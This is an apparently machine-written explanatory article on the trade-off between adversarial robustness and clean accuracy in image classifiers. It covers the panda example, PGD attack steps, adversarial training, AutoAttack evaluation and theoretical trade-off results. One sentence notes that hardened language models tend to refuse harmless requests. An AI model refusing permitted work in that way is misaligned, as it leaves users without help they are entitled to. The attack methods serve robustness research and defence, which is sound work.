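# Adversarial Robustness versus Accuracy: What Hardening a Model Costs a Defender, and When It Lowers Expected Loss

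## Standard loss, worst-case loss and hardened models

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, programs that score a picture against a fixed list of labels, such as "cat", "truck" or "panda", and give the highest-scoring label as the answer. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary pictures are easy to fool with slightly altered ones. The defence that has held up best is to train on altered pictures, but this usually leaves the model making more mistakes on ordinary ones. A standard model is trained only to be right on ordinary inputs, while a hardened model is trained or modified to resist altered ones. Whoever runs a classifier has to choose between the two, and the choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often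 anyone attacks.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers raised or lowered every value in the picture by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference.

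The alteration looks like static, but Goodfellow and colleagues computed it from the model. For each value in the picture, they found the gradient of the model's error, which shows whether raising the value would increase or decrease the error, and moved the value slightly in the direction that increased it. A weighted sum shows why such small changes matter. If a score adds up *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε*mn*. The effect grows with *n*, which is well above a hundred thousand for a photograph, while the shift per input stays at ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same arithmetic to apply.

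### Budgets and the two accuracies

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the limit on how far an attacker may change an input. Two measures of distance are in common use. The l-infinity distance (ℓ∞) between two pictures is the largest change to any single value. The l2 distance (ℓ2) is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The two measures permit different attacks. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten categories, each picture consists of 3,072 values. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can shift all of them at once by eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can't do that, but can change a single value by 0.5, taking it from mid-brightness to zero.

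Both budgets rest on the assumption that a change this small leaves the correct label unchanged, which is not always true at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from a small study with human judges, that roughly a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fitted their original labels.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker can alter each one within the budget. The attacker can also leave an input unchanged, so any input the model already gets wrong counts as an error in both measures, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

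### Two averages

Training needs a finer measure than right or wrong. A loss function *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) gives a number for how badly a model with parameters θ does on input *x* when the right label is *y*. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right label, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set the two quantities at issue side by side:

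$$\text{standard loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data *D*, and δ is the alteration. Standard loss is the average loss on unaltered inputs. Worst-case loss is the average loss when each input is replaced by its most damaging version within the budget.

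The second formula takes the worst case over alterations only. The pictures are still drawn from *D*, and easy and hard ones count equally. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, standard loss is one minus clean accuracy and worst-case loss is one minus robust accuracy. A model with a worst-case loss of 0.54 therefore still gets 46 pictures in 100 right when all 100 are attacked. A criterion that also took the worst case over pictures would give this model the same score as one that gets every picture wrong.

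Worst-case loss is the average loss when an attacker makes the most damaging change the budget allows to every input. A defender who expects one altered picture in a thousand will not face such a stream of inputs.

### Finding the worst alteration, and training on it

The maximum inside worst-case loss has no formula for a neural network, and computing it exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size. Attackers and defenders approximate it by search. The search that became standard is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, it goes like this:

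1. Add a random alteration of at most 8/255 to each value in the picture.
2. Run the model on the altered picture and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value.
3. Discard the size of each gradient, keep its sign, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value now lies more than 8/255 from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
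5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until ten rounds are complete.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, each round computes

$$\delta_{t} = \Pi\big(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta_{t-1}, y)\big)$$

The panda attack took a single step of full size. Many small steps make a stronger attack because the gradient shows how the loss changes only near the current input, and the attacker can recompute it after each step. The hardened CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a single step, 50.0% against seven small steps, and 45.8% against twenty.

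Adversarial training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise worst-case loss. The trainer runs PGD against the model on each picture in a batch, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping their original labels. Each batch needs fresh alterations because the model has changed since the last one. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that for smooth functions this adjustment is in a direction that lowers worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on altered pictures fall steadily.

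The network's robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on a half-and-half mixture of ordinary and one-step-altered handwritten digits, which cut its error on such altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step attacks at larger budgets, the networks learned to handle only that narrow set of alterations and had no resistance to PGD. Stronger attacks require more computation, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with ten rounds of PGD takes nine times as much as an ordinary one.

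Hardening also lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The accuracy gap is a hardened model's clean accuracy minus that of a comparable standard model, here about −8 points. Its size depends heavily on the choice of standard model.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

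Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the limit was tight. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture, got closely bunched losses, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This has held up rather well for their own models but was badly wrong for many later defences. Croce and Hein (2020) attacked 49 published models again in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 31.4% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' model lost 3 points and ended at 44.04%.

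PGD can fail to find adversarial examples even when a model is not robust. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant changes none of its answers, but it can push the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy had 79.67% robust accuracy under an improved PGD using cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under other attacks.

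Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that push the model toward a wrong answer. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

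RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models under uniform conditions, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set the perturbation budgets at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and its 100-category version, CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. They excluded models on which standard attacks tend to fail, such as those with randomized outputs. They also added a warning for cases where Square Attack clearly beats the gradient-based attacks, a sign that the gradients are misleading. The model that prompted the warning had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but 7.40% when Square Attack used 30 random starts instead of one.

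AutoAttack and RobustBench remain the field's reference points, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 hardened models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. However, accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a defence that adds spare "dummy" classes to a model's outputs and keeps 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack designed for those classes lowered this by 26.6 points, and a longer run lowered it further.

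These errors all make hardening look better to a defender than it is. A standard model has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so a weak test overstates robust accuracy only for the hardened model. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that a model's answer on a given input cannot change within a stated budget. The share of inputs with a correct and certified answer is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy, often a loose one.

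### Notation, and the four views

Comparing a standard and a hardened model on cost takes five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | clean accuracy |
| *r* | robust accuracy at a stated budget |
| ρ | attack share: the fraction of incoming inputs that an attacker has altered |
| *c*_ben | cost of one error on an ordinary (benign) input |
| *c*_att | cost of one error on an attacked input |

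Where both models appear, *a*_S and *r*_S refer to the standard model, and *a*_H and *r*_H to the hardened one. Expected loss is the average loss over the mix of ordinary and attacked inputs a model receives. It equals (1 − *a*)*c*_ben when no inputs are attacked (ρ = 0) and (1 − *r*)*c*_att when all of them are (ρ = 1). The two models may have equal expected loss at some attack share between 0 and 1, called the break-even share, ρ*. Using *r* assumes that real attackers are as capable as the one in the test and keep to the same budget. Less capable attackers would do less damage, and attackers who exceed the budget could do more.

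The literature offers differing views on why hardening lowers clean accuracy and on which loss defenders should minimise. Some researchers think the loss of accuracy is built into the task. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple classification problem in which any model with near-perfect clean accuracy must have near-zero robust accuracy, however much data it learns from. Others attribute it to too little data, overly simple models or badly chosen perturbation budgets, and expect it to shrink as these improve. On the choice of loss, one view is that defenders should plan for the worst input, since a low worst-case loss, as Mądry and colleagues stressed, protects against every allowed alteration, including those nobody has yet tried. Another is that they should minimise loss over the inputs they will actually receive. In that spirit, Bunzel compares lost clean accuracy to an insurance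 premium that may be acceptable at 2 points but prohibitive at 10.

Whether the loss of accuracy is avoidable depends on how large the accuracy gap is between comparable models, and on how much of it disappears with more data, more computing power or a combination of models. Whether to plan for the worst input depends on how often attacks come, whether attackers change their behaviour once a model is hardened, and whether hardening also helps with input changes that no attacker made, such as pictures from a new camera. The same questions apply to language models, but much of the downside of hardening them is that they refuse harmless requests.

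## The case that the accuracy cost is built into the task

The Bayes classifier is the rule with the highest possible accuracy on ordinary inputs, even given unlimited training data and computing power. It gives each input its most probable label, so it makes mistakes only where the input leaves the label uncertain. Researchers who think the accuracy loss from hardening is built into the task argue that this rule can itself be fragile. If so, a robust model has to follow a different rule that is less accurate on ordinary inputs, and more data and better training won't remove the loss.

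### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument for this view is the artificial classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of *d* + 1 numbers, or features. The feature *x*₁ is strong: it equals the label with probability *p* and its opposite otherwise. The other *d* features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η*y*, where η is small:

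$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at η*y* but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√*d*, here 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. Any η of at least 3/√*d* gives more than 99%.

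An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can change each feature by up to 0.06, which is far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. But the attacker can subtract 2η*y* from every weak feature, and these small changes add up as they do in the panda picture. Each mean moves from η*y* to −η*y*, so the weak features have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. Their average is still three standard deviations from zero, but on the wrong side, so it gives the right label about 0.1% of the time.

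The Bayes classifier for this problem weights both kinds of evidence optimally. With these settings, its clean accuracy is 99.95% and its robust accuracy is below 1%.

### A limit on every classifier

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*) when the budget is 2η or more.

For any classifier, let *u* be its error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and *v* its error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature disagrees, both averaged over the two labels. The strong feature agrees with probability *p*, so the clean error is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*, which is at most δ by assumption.

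Then let the attacker shift every weak feature by 2η toward the wrong label. Consider an input with label +1 whose strong feature is also +1. After the shift its weak features follow the distribution for label −1. The classifier can't distinguish it from an ordinary input with label −1 and a misleading strong feature. On inputs like that, it answers +1 only when it makes a mistake, which happens at rate *v*. So *v* is also the rate at which it gets the attacked input right. When the strong feature disagrees with the label, the same reasoning gives *u*. Putting the two cases together,

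$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;pv+(1-p)u\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big(pu+(1-p)v\big)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The middle step relies only on *p* being at least one half. Every correct answer under attack requires a wrong answer on a matching ordinary input, so a classifier with high accuracy on ordinary inputs has low accuracy under attack.

With *p* = 0.95, the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. Above 95%, each extra point of clean accuracy lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

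The proof makes no assumption about the classifier's form, its training or the amount of data used, so the result holds for deep networks as well as linear classifiers. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it too narrowly, as a theorem about linear classifiers. The attacker needs to know only the true label, not the model, so the same altered inputs defeat separately trained models. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why alterations computed against one real network often fool another.

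Tsipras and colleagues analysed adversarial training on this problem using a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier, with a slightly larger η of at least 4/√*d*. Ordinary training gives the classifier more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training, which minimises worst-case loss, sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, because each contributes η toward the right answer on average and an attacker can take away 2η. The resulting classifier has an accuracy of *p* on both measures. At *p* = 0.95, it gives up almost 5 points of clean accuracy and gains about 95 points of robust accuracy.

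### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe the same tension in a form that applies to any classifier and any data. A model fails on an input under attack if some alteration within the budget produces a wrong answer. There are two ways for this to happen. Either the model is already wrong on the unaltered input, or it is right there but wrong on some altered version. No input belongs to both groups, so the rates add up:

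$$\underbrace{\text{robust error}}_{1-r}\;=\;\underbrace{\text{natural error}}_{1-a}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{boundary error}}_{a-r}$$

Natural error is the error on ordinary inputs. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. The hardened CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a twenty-step attack, so its natural error is 12.7 points and its boundary error is 41.5.

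This equation is true by definition, and both terms could be zero, so it can't show that a trade-off exists. A trade-off arises only when moving the boundary away from the data forces the classifier to misclassify some inputs. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case where this happens. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. The Bayes classifier follows the strips and makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, so its robust error equals its natural error of 50%.

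The example makes the case a bit too easily, because an attacker who moves a point into the next strip changes its correct label, and a sensible budget would be too small to allow that. The Tsipras construction is harder to dismiss this way, because the strong feature still matches the original label 95% of the time after the attack.

### TRADES, and what happens when its weight changes

Zhang and colleagues used the decomposition to design a training method, TRADES, with a separate term for each kind of error. Counts of right and wrong answers are no use for gradient-based training, because a small change in the parameters usually changes no answers. The researchers therefore replaced both terms with smooth losses that together bound the robust error from above, and proved that no bound of this kind can be tighter for all data distributions at once. With *f*(*x*) for the model's output and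 *L* for the loss, the objective is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x),y\big)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The term on the left rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The term on the right penalises the model when an alteration to the input changes its output, whatever the correct label is. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains that in practice this penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues instead uses a single term, which compares the output on the altered input directly with the label.

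The weight 1/λ determines how much the penalty counts. In the strip example, a weight near zero leads to the Bayes classifier and a very large weight leads to the constant classifier. To find the worst alteration, the trainer adds a tiny random change to the picture and then runs PGD. The random change is needed because the gradient is zero at the original picture, where the two outputs are identical.

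Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ten different weights and tested them with PGD attacks. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a modest image network, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and twenty attack steps. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a small network with a budget of 0.1 and forty steps.

| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) | MNIST clean (%) | MNIST robust (%) |
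|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 99.38 | 92.18 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
| 0.6 | 87.50 | 43.37 | 99.33 | 93.87 |
| 0.8 | 87.11 | 44.17 | 99.31 | 94.32 |
| 1.0 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2.0 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 3.0 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 4.0 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 99.16 | 95.65 |
| 5.0 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

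On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls at every step and robust accuracy rises, but the robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost is far smaller at the end of the sweep than at the start. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.18 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.39. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole sweep, probably because the digits are an easier task, as Zhang and colleagues remark.

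The sweep looks like strong support for a built-in cost, but I would expect much the same table without one.

When a trainer minimises a weighted sum of two terms, raising the weight on one can't lower both at the minimum, because the earlier solution would then not have been the minimum. Some trade-off across the sweep of weights therefore follows from the objective. But the sweep covers only one method on one network, and other models can do better on both measures. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the Mądry model under the same attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 count beats every model in the table on both measures.

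### Exact results for Gaussian data

Mathematicians can calculate the best possible trade-off, which a measured curve can't show, for some simple kinds of data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) does this for two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. A share π of the inputs belongs to the class at μ, and the attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, which is smaller than the length of μ.

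The Bayes classifier for this problem measures how far an input lies along the line through the two centres and compares the result with a threshold. The optimal robust classifier does the same with a different threshold:

$$t_{\text{Bayes}}=\frac{q}{2\|\mu\|}\qquad\quad t_{\text{robust}}=\frac{q}{2(\|\mu\|-\varepsilon)}\qquad\quad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Against a straight boundary, the attacker's best move is to push every input a distance ε toward the other class, which has the same effect as moving each class's centre ε toward the other. The best straight boundary under attack is therefore the ordinary Bayes boundary for the closer clouds. Curved boundaries can't do better, even those a deep network could learn from unlimited data. This follows from a classical result that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, those with a single flat edge gain the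 least probability when they expand by ε in every direction.

If the classes are equally common, *q* is zero, both thresholds are zero, and the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. With unequal classes the thresholds differ and a cost is unavoidable. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with centres at distance 1 from the origin, a rarer class making up 20% of inputs, and a budget of 0.5. Their formulas give these values:

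| Rule | Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Rare-class inputs missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 38% |
| Most robust | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 65% |

The robust rule gives up 2.5 points of clean accuracy for 2.2 points of robust accuracy, and nearly all the damage is to the rare class. Always answering with the common class would score 80% on both measures, so hardening in this example moves the classifier most of the way toward ignoring the rare class. That is a bad trade if the defender wants to catch the rare class. Adding a third class can make the change abrupt. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three overlapping classes in a row, holding 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs, where a classifier that never chooses the middle class has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier.

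When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the cost appears even without any imbalance. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied a target that is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs plus noise of variance σ². Let θ₀ be the true weights and θ the model's. On ordinary inputs, the prediction error is Gaussian with variance *s*² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖². An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖ and will always push it further from the truth. Up to a constant scaling factor, the average squared errors are

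$$\text{ordinary}=s^2\qquad\quad \text{worst-case}=s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|\,s+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$$

Ordinary error is lowest at the true weights θ₀. Worst-case error also grows with the length of the weight vector θ, so the best robust model shrinks all the weights toward zero by a common factor, which raises the ordinary error. With σ and ‖θ₀‖ both equal to 1 and a budget of 0.5, the best robust weights are 52% of their true values. This lowers the worst-case error from 2.05 to 1.76 and raises the ordinary error from 1.00 to 1.23. These figures assume unlimited data; with few examples, adversarial training can lower the ordinary error too. Shrinking all the weights by a common factor does no harm in a balanced two-class problem, where only the sign of the score matters, but it does harm when the size of the prediction matters.

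### The October 2026 theorem on transformers

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extends this kind of result to a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The network trains on many two-class Gaussian tasks. It then classifies an input from a new task using labelled examples supplied with that input, without changing its parameters. The two classes are equally common, and the noise can be larger in some directions than in others.

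If λᵢ is the noise variance in direction *i* and μᵢ is the class mean, the most accurate rule gives that direction the weight μᵢ/λᵢ. The most robust rule uses μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. Adding τ mainly reduces the weights of low-noise directions. These directions help classify ordinary inputs even when the two classes differ only slightly along them, but an attacker can easily reverse such small differences.

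The effect appears with just two directions, one with mean 1 and variance 1 and the other with mean 0.2 and variance 0.04. The most accurate rule gives the low-variance direction five times the weight of the high-variance one, and has 92.1% clean accuracy but 60.3% robust accuracy against an ℓ2 budget of 0.32. The most robust rule gives the high-variance direction about one and a half times the weight of the low-variance one, and has 87.0% clean accuracy and 77.1% robust accuracy.

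Kumano proved that a sufficiently deep network, adversarially trained on unlimited tasks with unlimited examples, ends up with the robust weights. Its clean accuracy then stays a fixed amount below the best possible, however much data is added. There is no loss when the budget is zero. There is also none when every direction that helps to separate the classes has the same noise variance, because adding τ then rescales all the weights equally and changes no answers. This agrees with Dobriban and colleagues' finding that there is no trade-off for equally common round clouds.

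Kumano also tested transformers with ordinary attention on two-class tasks made from real photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy went from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the spread between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%.

### How large a forced cost can be

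An accuracy loss that no method can remove may still be tiny. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) calculated this loss for two equally common Gaussian classes and an ℓ∞ attacker with perturbation budget ε. If the features are independent, the loss is zero only when the means of all informative features have the same magnitude and that magnitude is at least ε, a condition they consider unimaginable in practice. Otherwise, the loss grows at most with the square of ε and shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. They conclude that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in principle at small budgets, though practical training rarely produces them.

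Morris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming Gaussian data. For two classes and a classifier of any shape, they bound the distance between the optimal robust boundary and the Bayes boundary. That distance is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners.

Both results are consistent with the Tsipras theorem because they concern small budgets, and what counts as small depends on the task. With equally informative, independent features of unit variance, the bound of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues applies only to budgets up to half the class mean per feature, whereas the attacker in the Tsipras construction has a budget of twice the mean. A budget of 0.06 is small compared with the strong feature and very large compared with the weak ones. The size of the unavoidable accuracy loss therefore depends on how much of the task's useful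 information comes from features weaker than the attacker's budget.

### From constructed tasks to photographs

Each of these proofs assumes a specific data distribution. They show that on some tasks, no model can have both the best possible standard accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy, no matter how much data and computing power go into training it. Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, so nobody can calculate the Bayes classifier for them or check whether it is fragile, and the evidence on them is therefore indirect.

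Tsipras and colleagues looked for their mechanism in MNIST by training a linear classifier to separate fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain strength. When they trained normally on only the most informative pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the construction predicts. But a linear classifier is too simple to classify digits well. When the same team hardened a convolutional network on all ten digits at the same budget of 0.2, its clean accuracy was 98.99%, against 99.31% for the standard network, and its robust accuracy was 92.86%. Most of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in the linear case therefore seems to come from the classifier rather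 than the digits.

People are an obvious counterexample to the view that the loss of accuracy is built into the task, since they recognise objects accurately and small pixel changes don't bother them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models exploit brittle features that people ignore. The last few points of clean accuracy would then come from those features, which fits the built-in view. They also reply that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's models may still rely on brittle features and lose accuracy when hardening takes them away. That may well be true, but it gives up the built-in view, because the loss would then come from how models learn and not from the task. Critics also argue that the classes in standard picture sets lie far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate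 and robust.

There is even less evidence about text. Kumano's network is related to those in language models, but its inputs are lists of Gaussian random numbers, and none of these theorems describes the distribution of sentences.

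## The case that the cost comes from limited data, simple models or badly chosen perturbations

Some classifier for real photographs may be both accurate and robust, even though hardened models lose accuracy. If so, the loss comes from things researchers can change, such as the amount of training data, the kind of model or the training objective. The usual reason to think such a classifier exists is that pictures with different labels look very different.

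### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's classes). For each training and test image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

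| Picture set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

An attacker can turn two pictures into the same altered picture only if the originals lie within 2ε of each other. The closest pair in every dataset is further apart than that. In CIFAR-10, it is 0.212 apart, while 2ε is 0.062. The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 pictures, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

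Yang and colleagues then proved that if inputs from different classes always lie at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate even when an attacker moves each input by less than *r*. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2*r* from any other. After an attacker moves it by less than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others, so the answer doesn't change. With the CIFAR-10 distance, *r* is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

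This classifier's scores change gradually near the data, a property called local Lipschitzness. Yang and colleagues treat this property as a training target because a model can be fully accurate without changing its answer abruptly close to any real image.

The proof requires a gap between the classes across all pictures that could occur, but the measurements cover only finite samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turn up in the test sets. A sample from the Tsipras problem would pass the same check, even though no classifier for that problem is both highly accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features, the closest two inputs with opposite labels in a sample of 50,000 would typically be about 4.4 apart, over 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. Two inputs count as far apart under ℓ∞ if they differ a lot in a single feature,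 and with thousands of noisy features they almost always do. The measured distances therefore rule out extensive overlap between the classes, but they are weak evidence that an accurate and robust rule exists.

### How much more data robust learning needs

Even if such a rule exists, learning it may take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two Gaussian classes centred on θ and −θ, where each of the *d* features has a centre value of about +1 or −1. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, can grow as fast as *d*^(1/4). The learner flips the sign of the negative-class examples, averages all the examples to estimate θ, and uses the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

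With *d* = 10,000, σ = 5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, each weight learned from one example is the true +1 or −1 plus an error of around 5. These errors mostly cancel out over 10,000 features, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. Under attack they add up, because the attacker shifts every feature by 0.5 against the sign of its weight. The weights average about 4 in absolute value, so the attack lowers a score that averages 10,000 by about 20,000, and robust accuracy is close to zero. With ten examples, the errors shrink and the weights' average absolute value falls to about 1.5. The attack then lowers the score by about 7,500, and robust accuracy is about 99%.

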